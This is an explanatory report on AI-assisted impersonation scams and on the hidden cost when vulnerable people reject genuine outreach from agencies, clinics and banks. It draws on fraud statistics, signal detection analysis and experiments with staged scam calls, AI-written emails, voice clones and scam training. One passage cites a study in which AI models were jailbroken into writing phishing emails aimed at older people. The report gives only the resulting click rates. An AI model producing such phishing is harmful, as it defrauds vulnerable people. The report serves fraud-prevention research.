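# When AI scams make vulnerable people refuse genuine contact, and who bears the cost

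## Two harms from impersonation scams, and how to count them

In an impersonation scam, a criminal poses as an agency, company or person the victim trusts. These scams are old, but artificial intelligence has made them cheaper to run. Chat programs write fluent messages in an official tone, and voice cloning turns a short recording into speech that sounds like a particular person. The scams can harm people in two ways, and official fraud statistics cover only one.

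Direct harm is the money, data and wellbeing a person loses to a scam. Text messages about unpaid road tolls are a common example. In 2025 they contributed to a 40% rise in reports of government impersonation to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC (2026) explains that the messages may copy real toll programmes such as EZ-Pass and SunPass, and that they threaten late fees or a suspended vehicle registration unless the driver pays immediately. A driver who pays loses the money and probably a card number too.

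Refusal harm is what a person loses by ignoring or rejecting genuine outreach because they think it is a scam. Genuine outreach is contact that a real agency, bank, clinic or charity starts in order to help or inform someone. Suppose a county benefits office calls a woman to tell her that a form is missing and that her food assistance will stop at the end of the month. She has had three fake Medicare calls that week, so she hangs up, and the assistance stops.

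Genuine callers and scammers sometimes use the same name. Criminals often pose as the FTC, and FTC staff phone older people who have lost money to these impostors or who seem to be in the middle of the scam. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) describes these calls and also cites an FTC consumer alert headed "No, FTC 'agents' with badge numbers aren't calling you". The alert is accurate, but someone who remembers it as "the FTC never rings people" will hang up on the staff member trying to protect her pension. The FBI, which makes similar calls to scam victims, has the same problem.

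### Who is vulnerable

The people with most at stake are older, disabled and low-income people, migrants, past victims, and digitally excluded people, who lack the devices, connection, skills or confidence to use online services. Many of them depend on offices contacting them first, for example about a benefit renewal or a care visit. Digitally excluded people also lack the easiest way to check a message, which is to log in to the real account.

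Scammers single out some of these groups. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists alerts about criminals who posed as health insurers and Chinese police to target Chinese speakers in the United States, and about a scheme aimed at Middle Eastern students. Scammers also target past victims with "recovery scams", posing as lawyers or officials who offer to get the stolen money back. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports more than 10,500 such complaints in 2025 and an estimated $1.4 billion in losses. A real investigator who rings with the same offer will sound much like a scammer. A Gallup survey of more than 5,100 US adults, summarised by the Wisconsin accountants' institute (WICPA) in *Americans lost $68B to scams in 2025, study finds* (2026), found that lower-income adults, people of colour and people without a bachelor's degree were more likely to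 have been victims.

Age alone is a poor marker of vulnerability to scams. *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025), found that 73% of US adults had experienced an online scam or attack, that these were common in every age group, and that 21% had lost money. The trade publication MediaPost notes that adults aged 18 to 29 were the hardest hit. People over 60 are less likely than younger adults to tell the FTC they lost money, and about 74% of their fraud reports involve no loss. When they do lose money, they lose more, with a median loss of $900 for people over 60 and $1,650 for those over 80.

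Tests of phishing, in which fake messages try to get people's passwords or card details, have given conflicting results on how age affects susceptibility. The review *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists a study of 985 people in which susceptibility fell with age, one of 192 people that found no difference, and a much larger one in which older people did worse. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, conclude that research has reached no consensus. How much a person depends on the caller and how easily she can check who it is probably matter more than her age.

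### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. People aged 60 and over lost $7.748 billion of that, 59% more than the year before, at an average of $38,500 per complaint. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the losses across all ages. Government impersonation accounted for 32,424 complaints and $798 million in losses. People aged 60 and over lost $413 million of that, about twice their 2024 figure.

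The FTC counts impostor scams separately, and it says people reported losing $3.5 billion to them in 2025. That includes nearly $1 billion lost to scammers posing as businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million to scammers posing as government agencies. Reported losses to all fraud were about $16 billion. Adding the FTC's and FBI's totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints.

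Both agencies count people who complained, and most victims never do. In its report on older consumers, the FTC tried to correct its 2024 figures for this, using a study that compared customer records from nine FTC fraud cases with the complaints database. About 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. Dividing reported losses by those rates raises the total from $12.8 billion to $195.9 billion for everyone, and from $2.4 billion to $81.5 billion for older adults. The estimates are weakest for large losses. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size make up 93% of the money people report. If every victim who loses that much complains, the estimates drop to $31.3 billion and $10.1 billion. The Gallup survey's $68 billion for 2025 lies between the low and high totals for everyone,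 which is mildly reassuring, though it covers a different year.

IC3 tags a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI. In 2025, the tagged complaints numbered 22,364, with $893 million in losses, $352 million of it from people over 60. They accounted for about 4% of all reported losses. The tag can miss cases, because a victim who never realised that software wrote the messages will not mention AI. AI-tagged investment losses came to $632 million out of more than $8 billion, which the FBI takes as a sign that many victims do not know AI was involved. The tag can also include cases where a person did all the deceiving, such as a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" product. The FBI's comparison for older adults has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so it cannot show a trend.

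The tagged share is very small for the scams that matter most here. It covers 260 of the 32,424 government-impersonation complaints and $7 million of the $798 million in losses. Losses to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice may imitate a relative in trouble, came to a little over $5 million.

There appears to be no official total for refusal harm. The FBI's crime types don't cover it, since hanging up on a real clinic is not a crime, and the FTC's report on older consumers does not count it. The people involved are also badly placed to report it. The woman who hung up on the benefits office thinks she avoided a scam, while the office notes that it could not reach her, as it would if she had moved. If she reports the call to the FTC, whose database relies on consumers' own reports, her mistake is recorded as a fraud she avoided.

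Estimating the harm from refusals would require the number of genuine contacts, the share that people refuse because they suspect a scam, and the cost of each refusal, allowing for people who later get the service another way. Agencies should know how many people they contact. The share refused on suspicion is harder to measure and requires a test that includes genuine messages.

### Detection ability and caution

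Researchers can run such a test using signal detection theory, a method for scoring judgements made under uncertainty. Participants sort a mix of genuine and fake messages. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of phishing, used twenty emails of each kind. Calling a fake message a scam counts as a hit, and calling a genuine one a scam counts as a false alarm. Outside the experiment, a missed fake can lead to direct harm and a false alarm to refusal harm.

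The two rates yield two separate scores. Detection ability, written d′, is how well someone tells genuine messages from fakes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Caution is how readily someone calls a message a scam, whether or not it is one. The usual measure is c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values, so a lower c means more caution. Three invented people show the difference.

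| Person | Hits (of 20 fakes) | False alarms (of 20 genuine) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 14 | 6 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Ben, about as able as Ann but more cautious | 18 | 12 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Carla, more able than Ann | 18 | 2 | 2.56 | 0 |

Ben and Carla catch the same number of fakes, so they would rank equally in loss statistics, even though Ben has turned away twelve genuine messages in the process.

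Real tests also have a bias. The emails in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, a study that includes older adults, came with a notice that some were phishing. People don't get such a notice at home, and it may well make them more suspicious than usual.

The evidence on age looks different when ability and caution are considered separately. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of tests with news headlines, found that older participants told true from false better than younger ones and were also more inclined to call any headline false. On phishing, *'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024) summarises earlier work in which older adults were more suspicious but still easier to deceive. The two literatures disagree about ability but agree that older people are more cautious, and caution produces false alarms.

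Training can make people more cautious without making them more accurate. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis of experiments with a game that teaches players to spot fake news. In all but two cases, the game made players more willing to call news false but no better at telling true news from false.

### When ignoring every caller pays

How much caution makes sense depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that a contact is genuine and B its value to the person if it is. Let q be the chance that a fake deceives someone who responds, and L the loss if it does. For a person who cannot tell the contacts apart, responding pays on average when

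p × B > (1 − p) × q × L

For example, if B = $300, L = $1,000 and q = 5%, each fake costs a responder $50 on average, and responding pays if p is above 50/350, or about 14%. If better fakes raise q to 10%, the average cost of a fake doubles to $100 and the threshold rises to 100/400, or 25%.

Now suppose one in five of the contacts a person receives is genuine, so p = 20%. Before the fakes improved, responding brought her $60 in benefits per contact and cost her $40 in scam losses. Afterwards the benefits are the same but the losses are $80, so she does better to ignore everyone. Her scam losses then fall to zero, and the fraud statistics would improve. But she is $20 per contact worse off than before, because she no longer claims the $60 in benefits.

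More fakes have the same effect as better fakes. At q = 5%, responding is worthwhile only if there are fewer than six fakes for every genuine contact, and at q = 10% the limit is three.

A caller check is any procedure that lets the person contacted confirm who is contacting them. A perfect check would remove the scam losses and leave the $60, so it restores the benefit only if it costs her less than $60 per contact, and she has to run it on all five contacts to find the genuine one. Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the time, effort and stress of dealing with an institution. This burden is heavier for someone who spends an hour on hold using prepaid phone credit, or who needs a lift to the local office.

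Poverty makes both kinds of mistake more harmful. Losing $1,000 to a scam hurts more when the money was for rent, which is a reason to ignore callers, but missing a $300 benefit also hurts more, which is a reason to answer. If hardship doubles both harms, the threshold for answering a call stays the same.

The rule is crude. Someone who is fairly good at detecting scams can apply it to each contact separately, answering those that look likely to be genuine. People also do not decide by explicit calculation. *Many phish in the 𝒞*, a paper on modelling responses to phishing, stresses that scammers exploit emotion and intuition, and objects to models that give each person one fixed way of deciding.

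Cormac Herley, then at Microsoft Research, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore computer security advice are behaving sensibly. In his view, advice is worth following only if the effort is less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, following the advice against it should take each user less than one second a day. He put phishing losses at $60 million a year across 180 million online Americans, or 33 cents each. One minute a day of all those people's time, valued at twice the minimum wage, would cost $15.9 billion a year.

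The same wish to save effort can explain why Herley's users ignore warnings and why people who suffer refusal harm apply them too broadly. Hanging up on every stranger is about the easiest way to follow the advice "beware of callers". Herley also noted that people who never become victims may be harmed if they grow afraid of banking or shopping online, as happens with refusal harm.

His numbers are out of date. Gallup's $68 billion is about $270 per US adult, which at his hourly rate would justify around three minutes of precaution a day. Three minutes is an upper limit, because the $68 billion covers every kind of scam and no advice would stop them all. Even so, a few quick habits now easily pass his test. He also relied on banks refunding stolen money, but the US rule he cited covers transfers the customer did not authorise, and people who fall for a fake bank's security alert often move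 the money themselves.

### The links from AI to a lost service

This arithmetic does not show that AI changes p or q. To blame AI for a lost service, we would have to show that AI produced more or better fakes, that the public noticed and grew more cautious, that this caution led people to refuse genuine outreach, and that they missed something they would otherwise have received as a result.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes fakes better and more numerous. The FBI describes investment scammers who use it to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target. But scammers can send fake toll texts without AI. In the Pew survey, 68% of adults expected AI to make online scams more common. That expectation could make people more cautious even where AI fakes are rare, in which case the cause would be news about AI more than the scams.

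People are also cautious for reasons unrelated to AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that most Americans get scam calls, texts and emails at least weekly. The authorities also deliberately encourage suspicion. In June 2026 the FTC and other agencies, with banks, Google and Microsoft as partners, ran a campaign called "Never Ever" about things that real agencies and businesses never do. Measuring AI's share of this caution would require comparing people who differ only in their exposure to AI fakes or to news of them.

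How much a person loses by refusing a genuine call depends heavily on the institution. A patient who hangs up on her clinic and then rings the number on her appointment card loses five minutes, but if a benefits office calls once and then closes the file, the person who hung up loses the benefit.

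## Staged scams: a fake agency call, AI-written emails and cloned voices

Complaint figures leave out the people who ignored a scam and most of those who fell for one. Researchers can include them by staging a scam and recording how every target reacts. The most realistic of these experiments used no AI, but it is still the best starting point because it measures what a human caller could already achieve and gives a rough idea of how the same people would have responded to a real agency.

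### A call from the "US Retirement Protection Task Force"

In late 2021, 644 older people in the Chicago area began to hear from a fake agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force. Researchers at Rush University Medical Center had invented it with the investor education foundation of FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

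The fake agency sent everyone two letters, a month apart. A live agent also phoned each person twice, and the 223 people with a valid email address got emails as well. Each time, the agency claimed that there was unusual activity on a file that mattered for the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits, and that it needed to know whether the person had authorised it. The letters gave a toll-free number and a website.

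All 644 participants belonged to the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study whose members take cognitive tests every year. Their average age was 85.6, 78% were women, 92% were white, and they averaged 16 years of education. Eighty-two had dementia. They had consented to the study, but an ethics board let the researchers stage the scam without telling them.

The agent reached 125 people on the first call and another 61 on the second, and 17 more called the toll-free number. Yu and colleagues sorted everyone into three groups by what happened on the phone.

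| Group | People | With dementia | Cognition | Financial literacy | Scam awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not engage | 441 (68.5%) | 14.3% | −0.05 | 74.7% | 2.17 |
| Engaged with scepticism | 97 (15.1%) | 4.1% | 0.19 | 80.0% | 2.25 |
| Engaged without scepticism | 106 (16.4%) | 14.2% | 0.01 | 72.8% | 2.55 |

Cognition scores are in standard units, with zero close to the average. Financial literacy is the share of test questions a person got right. The scam awareness scale runs from 1 to 7, and a higher score means *less* awareness.

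The sceptics asked what the task force was, questioned the caller's motives or refused to cooperate, and gave no personal information. Nearly three-quarters of the 106 unsceptical people gave some, which amounts to 12% of the whole sample. Close to 5% of the sample gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Nearly four in ten of those who spoke to the agent therefore disclosed something, far above the 5% and 10% success rates in the previous section's worked example, although giving away four digits is not yet a loss of money.

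Even someone who only confirmed that she had not changed her address was counted as unsceptical. But a real scam might well have succeeded more often, because criminals use the names of real agencies and put pressure on people, and the Rush agent did neither. Yu and colleagues also point out that their participants were mostly white and highly educated, and they expect a higher rate among older people generally.

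The sceptics had the highest scores for cognition and financial literacy and the lowest rate of dementia. The unsceptical group knew least about scams. When the researchers left out the 82 people with dementia, the unsceptical group still knew least about scams, but the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant. Age, loneliness and general trust in other people did not distinguish the groups. The result for trust is a little surprising, since one might expect trusting people to trust a caller.

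Of the 17 people who rang the toll-free number, 12 engaged without scepticism, compared with 94 of the 186 who answered a call. Yu and colleagues infer that people who ring in are more vulnerable. Callers may instead have thought that ringing was a way to check the story, even though the number came from the same letter. Seventeen callers are too few to show which explanation is right.

### How a real agency would have fared

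Yu and colleagues call ignoring the contact "far and away the best strategy of preventing fraud victimization", which is true when the task force is fake. But if Social Security had sent those letters and made those calls because 644 people were about to lose a payment, it would have spoken to 203 of them and missed about two-thirds.

Some of the missing 441 will have been out, asleep or unable to hear the phone, so 68.5% is an upper limit on the share of people who stayed away because they suspected a scam. The second call reached 61 people whom the first had missed, and a third call would probably have reached a few more.

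The groups also leave out anything people did away from the phone. The website recorded 246 visits, but the researchers could identify only 20 participants, because visitors were identifiable only if they typed in a code from the letter or email. If every visit came from a different person in the group that did not engage, only 195 people, or 30% of the sample, would have ignored the contact altogether. That is an extreme assumption, since some people will have visited twice and some visitors belonged to the other groups. Someone who rang the real Social Security office, learned that the task force was bogus and threw the letter away would also count as not engaging, despite doing what a fraud adviser would recommend.

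Dementia is another reason people did not respond. Of the 82 people with dementia, 63 (77%) did not engage, compared with 67% of everyone else. Yu and colleagues suggest that responding to any approach, legitimate or fraudulent, requires a certain level of cognitive function. The people least able to manage their own benefits may therefore be the hardest for a genuine caller to reach, even when they suspect nothing.

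The conversations give a better measure of distrust. Of the 186 people who answered a call, 92 were sceptical, about half. This may still overstate how many would refuse a real agency, because asking "what is the USRPTF?" counted as scepticism, and a real agency would have had a good answer. But a real agency's name might do little to reassure someone who has heard criminals use it.

### Who answers an unknown number

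When the Rush agent first called, 19% of people answered, which is an ordinary rate. In AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud*, 21% of adults said they answer at least half the time when someone they don't know calls. The figure was 16% for people aged 50 and over and 25% for younger adults. AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, surveyed 1,696 people in January 2026 through a panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

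People in other countries are also reluctant to answer calls from unknown numbers. In YouGov's *Would you or would you not typically answer your phone* (2025), 28% of 6,315 adults in Britain said they would typically answer such a call and 69% said they would not. Hiya, a company that sells call protection, surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries in December 2025 and January 2026. According to Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel*, 14% answer an unidentified call immediately, 28% reject it immediately and 41% wait to see whether the caller leaves a voicemail.

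The volume of scams gives people a good reason to ignore their phones. In AP-NORC's February poll, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), older adults were more likely than younger ones to get suspected scams every day.

Letting calls go to voicemail is the usual compromise, and AARP recommends it. This is much better for a genuine agency than a rejected call, because the message gets through. But the recipient then has to decide whether to ring back, and on which number. If she uses the number in the message, she is in the same position as the 17 people who rang the fake task force.

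### AI-written emails

In the Rush experiment, people wrote the letters and a person made the calls. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer got one to three emails, 268 in all, and a web server recorded who opened the link.

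Twelve people clicked, or 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 18%. The researchers describe these people as "compromised", but they measured only clicks, which led to a page explaining the study. Nobody lost money or typed a password. Some of the 12 agreed to an interview, and one of them, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, which his bank stopped.

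The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, and several messages arrived within a few days. Heiding and Lermen think this made people more careful than they would be at home. If so, the real rate is higher than 11%. The two results are not directly comparable, partly because the Rush participants had no such warning, and partly because the Rush agent talked to people, while the emails needed only a click to succeed.

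The study cannot show what AI added, because no participant received an email written by a human scammer. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier study with different participants, makes that comparison with emails that used public information about each recipient. Emails written entirely by AI got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts. AI emails that a person had touched up got 56%, and a control email got 12%.

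The AI did as well as a skilled person, at least on this measure, and human editing barely helped. A criminal no longer needs an expert to write each personal message, so it is now affordable to target people who have too little money to justify an expert's time. A pensioner with $2,000 in savings may now get an email as good as the one a company's finance director used to get.

Heiding and Lermen also sent no genuine emails, so their result says nothing about caution.

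### Cloned and computer-generated voices

Voice cloning matters for the other common kind of impersonation scam, in which the caller pretends to be someone the victim knows. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and ran two tests on 604 listeners.

In the first test, 304 listeners heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices were AI. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a similar test on a larger scale, with 1,290 listeners, recordings of 100 public figures and a different cloning service. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person" in each study. The 2025 figures are medians across listeners, and the 2026 figures are averages across pairs of clips.

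| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

People do not seem to be learning to hear the difference between cloned and real voices. Clones convinced listeners less often in the 2026 study than in the 2025 one, but listeners in the newer study were also much worse at recognising one person in two real clips. Tang and Groh took their recordings from interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different on different occasions. In both studies, clones got about 85% as many "same person" answers as real recordings did, though the match is probably partly luck because the two designs differ so much.

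When listeners heard two real recordings of one person, they recognised them as the same voice 69% of the time. The same mistake could lead someone to refuse a genuine call. A daughter ringing from a hospital corridor with a cold may sound less like herself than a clone made from a clean recording.

In the second test, Barrington and colleagues told 300 other listeners that some clips were AI-generated and asked them to label each one as real or AI. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. On the measure from the previous section, their detection ability was about 0.7, lower than the invented Ann's 1.05. A person who judged voices as well as these listeners, and hung up whenever one sounded artificial, would hang up on about 60% of the clones and about a third of the real callers.

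Listeners did better on longer clips in this second test. The clips averaged about five seconds, so a full phone call might give people more to judge by. A scammer on a real call can also answer questions, plead and cry, which gives the target more to listen to and less time to think.

Listeners in Tang and Groh's study also failed to name the first speaker in 78% of trials, even though the speakers were public figures. Another study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, suggests that people may find clones of their partners and close friends less convincing because they know those voices far better, but it did not test this. The missing test matters because fake distress calls usually target parents and grandparents.

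A scammer posing as a government office can use any plausible voice, because the person being called doesn't know what the office's staff sound like. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of voice by playing 16 openings of scam calls about bank fraud, tax and prizes. Two American men had recorded eight of them, and stock AI voices read the same scripts for the other eight.

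The 22 listeners gave the right answer 37.5% of the time. The paper describes this as worse than guessing, which is too harsh because listeners could also answer "unsure", and the researchers marked every "unsure" as wrong. Their ability to tell AI voices from human ones is a more useful measure, and it was close to zero. For six of the eight AI clips, the most common answer was "human", and for five of the eight human clips it was "AI". Listeners took "um" and "uh" as signs of a real person, but the scripts for both kinds of voice contained them.

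The study was small, with 22 participants, only five of them aged 60 or over. All 16 calls were scams, including the eight with human voices, which shows why spotting AI is the wrong goal for someone at home. Some listeners guessed "AI" because they assumed that banks use automated systems, and many banks do. A genuine pharmacy reminder may also use a synthetic voice, and a criminal may make the call himself, so even someone who always recognised AI would not know which calls to trust.

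People can't easily learn to detect AI voices by ear. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not help them tell it from real speech.

Older people may find AI voices even harder to detect, though the evidence is mixed. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but their listeners were 35 on average and none was older than 77. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites a study of people aged 18 to 64 in which older German speakers were less likely to detect AI audio. In *When fakes feel real*, older adults were more inclined than younger ones to mistake AI images for real ones. None of these voice studies focused on people in their eighties, like the participants in the Rush experiment.

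### From convincing fakes to missed calls

These experiments are good evidence that AI can produce emails and voices that fool many people, with far less effort than before. That is the first link between AI and a lost service. Laboratory tests cannot show how often scammers use these emails and voices against older people.

It is much harder to show that AI is why people stopped answering the phone. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) reported that 19% generally picked up. That was two years before the release of ChatGPT. The figure is only roughly comparable with AARP's 21% because the questions differed, but most Americans had clearly stopped answering unknown callers before convincing AI voices were cheap, and ordinary robocalls and human scammers were enough to cause that.

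AI could still have made people more cautious since then. The share of people who told AARP they answer at least half the time fell from 25% in its previous survey to 21% in 2026, and from 20% to 16% among people aged 50 and over. Changes that small could be partly sampling error. In Hiya's survey, 34% of people said that scams had lowered their trust in phone calls over the past year, according to Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread*.

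In *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks*, Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, reports that 82% of Americans ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam, up from 59% in 2024. The company blames AI, and 78% of its respondents knew that scammers use it. But those who ignored calls or texts gave fear of scams as their reason, and people can also fear scams that don't use AI. Truecaller, like Hiya, sells a remedy for the problem it describes. The 23-point jump is hard to reconcile with the small change in AARP's surveys, although AARP asked about a different behaviour.

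The evidence about lost services is even thinner. The privacy company Cloaked surveyed 1,000 Americans, and the trade publication Information Security Buzz reported the results in July 2026. Two-thirds said they had missed an important call because they ignored an unknown number, and one in three had missed a call from a doctor, hospital or other healthcare provider. Others had missed calls from pharmacies, banks and government agencies.

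People can report a missed call only if they later found out who rang, often because the caller left a message or tried again. The Cloaked figure therefore includes both trivial and serious cases and leaves out some of the worst.

None of the experiments in this section sent anyone a genuine contact. The Rush team could have had a real agency call half of the participants with a real message, and the email researchers could have included a real appointment reminder. About half the people who talked to the fake agency doubted it, but without that comparison we don't know how many would have doubted a real one.

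## Scam warnings tested on genuine messages as well as fakes

Warnings about impersonation scams from agencies, banks and charities can make people better at spotting scams or only more cautious. A few experiments on scam education have included genuine messages, which makes it possible to tell these effects apart.

### Tips for phone users in Kenya

*Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) reports the most useful of these tests, run in Kenya, where most people use their phones to send money and scammers often reach them by text. In an online survey, 1,000 people judged whether each of twelve text messages was a scam. Eight were scams that had circulated in Kenya, and four were genuine messages from banks and telephone companies. The researchers picked messages that were hard to classify, which their own coders had disagreed about or felt unsure of.

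Participants judged six messages, four scams and two genuine. A randomly chosen half then spent about a minute looking at a graphic of the tips that Kenyan banks and phone companies usually give, which warn about typos, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs or passwords. Everyone then judged six more messages.

In that second round, people who had seen no tips correctly identified 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages. The tips raised the first figure by 8 percentage points and lowered the second by 9. Overall accuracy rose by 2 points, which is not statistically significant, and only because the test had twice as many scams as genuine messages. With equal numbers, it would have fallen by about half a point. Detection ability, calculated from these averages, was about 1.05 with or without the tips, while c, which falls as people grow more cautious, went from about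 0 to −0.22.

Kubilay and colleagues paid a random half of the participants for each correct answer, and payment made no difference to accuracy, so carelessness does not explain the result. The tips also made people more confident in their answers overall. People given tips misjudged more genuine messages than people without tips, but were about as confident in those judgements.

The tips made people more likely to misjudge the two genuine messages that had at least one of the features the tips warned about, but not the two that had none. This suggests that people applied the tips as instructed and that the official messages had the features people were told to watch for. But the tips also helped people catch the one scam that had none of the listed features, which looks more like general caution. The test had too few messages of each kind to show which explanation is right, and the researchers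 treat this part of their analysis as exploratory. They also noticed urgent wording, capital letters and shortened links in other official messages from banks and from Safaricom, the company behind Kenya's main mobile money service.

The tips improved overall accuracy only for people with education beyond secondary school and for those who used at least five digital financial services. Since 73% of the sample had post-secondary education and nearly everyone in it had internet access, the tips would probably help a smaller share of the Kenyan population.

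The advice about typos is also out of date. Scammers can use a chat program to write clean text, and a genuine message from a hurried bank clerk may contain typos. The experiment provides no evidence about AI scams, because the researchers collected their messages in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

### Email training for students and older adults

*Spot the Scam*, a University of California, Los Angeles, study by Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), found the same pattern with emails. It tested 106 younger adults, mostly students, and 108 older adults aged 54 to 81. Each person judged 24 emails before training and 24 different ones afterwards, and half of each set were genuine.

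One group read a list of common signs of a scam, such as a wrong sender address, misspellings and urgency. Another group read the list and then had to click on the suspicious parts of three scam emails. A control group saw the same three emails but no list.

After the training, the people who had practised clicking caught 81% of the scams, compared with 67% in the control group. But they accepted only 46% of the genuine emails, down from 59% before, while the control group accepted 63%. No group's ability to tell scams from genuine emails changed. Both kinds of training made people more cautious, and younger and older adults responded similarly.

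Before the training, people who felt surer of their judgement about a genuine email were more often right. Afterwards, among those who had practised clicking, the surer people felt, the more likely they were to be wrong. Someone who is sure that an email from her pension provider is fake has little reason to ring and check.

Alberts and colleagues nevertheless welcome the extra caution. They compare it to airport security, where missing a weapon is far worse than searching an innocent bag. But false alarms do little harm only if people follow them up. A screener who suspects a bag opens it, finds nothing and hands it back, whereas someone who suspects a genuine email usually deletes it.

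The Kenyan results allow a rough estimate of the tips' cost, using the earlier invented stakes in which a genuine contact is worth $300, a successful scam costs $1,000 and one contact in five is genuine. Out of 100 contacts, the tips would lead a person to reject about 6.4 more fakes and 1.8 more genuine messages. If 5% of fakes succeed against people who respond, she avoids $320 in losses but gives up $540 in benefits, leaving her $220 worse off. If 10% succeed, she avoids $640 in losses and ends up $100 better off. More convincing fakes therefore strengthen the case for tips like these, even though people miss just as many genuine messages.

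### Training that did not add distrust

Some training has done better. In *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* (Robb and Wendel, 2021), people practised on three genuine and three fake messages that appeared to come from the Social Security Administration, which pays US retirement and disability benefits. After each guess, they learned the right answer and saw notes on the clues, such as where a link really led. The training took about four and a half minutes. Other participants read tips, the agency's existing scam warnings or, as a control, an article about internet addiction.

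Between one and thirteen days later, 712 people judged twelve new messages, seven fake and five genuine, that came from or imitated Social Security, Amazon, the Red Cross and others. The control group got 8.1 right on average, and the people who had practised got 8.9. Practice reduced both kinds of mistake, with people accepting 1.8 fakes instead of 2.2 and rejecting 1.3 genuine messages instead of 1.7. The written tips and the agency's own warnings had no significant effect on either kind.

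The training helped people judge emails but not text messages, probably because most phones don't let people inspect a link or a sender in the way the training taught. The benefit also shrank over time. People tested about three and a half days after the training got 1.1 more answers right than the control group, and those tested after about eleven and a half days got 0.6 more.

Robb and Wendel repeated the experiment with a realistic email program and a two-week delay. Trained people still accepted fewer fakes. They also rejected slightly fewer genuine messages than the control group, but that difference was not significant. After four weeks the training had no significant effect. A follow-up study with a third researcher also found that the training did not make people mistrust genuine messages and that the gains declined after two weeks. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College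 summarises that study in *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*. So there is fairly good evidence that practice with feedback does not add distrust, but only one test has clearly shown that it reduces distrust.

The control group's mistakes are worth a look too, because they show how people treat genuine messages without any training.

| Genuine message | Control group who called it fake | Trained group who called it fake |
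|---|---|---|
| Letter saying that Social Security "is contacting a few people" | 53% | 41% |
| Email about replacement Social Security cards | 36% | 15% |
| Red Cross text asking for plasma donors | 48% | 54% |

The change for the Red Cross text could be due to chance. Half of an untrained group rejected a real letter from a benefits agency, which is a lot even allowing for the extra suspicion that such tests can cause. People with lower incomes rejected very slightly more genuine messages, and age made no clear difference.

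In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021), some of the roughly 2,000 US adults watched a three-minute video about investment fraud or read the same material as text. The material explained five tricks that fraudsters use, such as promising huge returns and creating urgency. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one genuine offer from a large brokerage.

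| Average interest in investing | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offer |
|---|---|---|
| No education | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 |

Burke and colleagues conclude that the education helped people spot fraud without putting them off investing generally. The immediate results only partly support this, since interest in the genuine offer also fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Six months later, both the protection and the reluctance had disappeared among people who had received the education without a reminder. People who had received a reminder after three months were still less interested in the frauds than people who had received no fraud education (5.2 against 5.8), and were not significantly less interested in genuine offers.

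The reminder group is the best evidence here that education can produce a lasting gain in detection without a lasting increase in caution, but nearly all of the benefit went to people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. The text on its own seems to have backfired for the third of participants with the lowest cognitive scores. Six months later, they rated their risk of losing money on the frauds lower than similar people who had received no fraud education rated theirs. Interest in a brokerage's offer is also only a rough guide to how someone would treat genuine outreach, since turning down an investment usually does much less harm than missing a benefit renewal.

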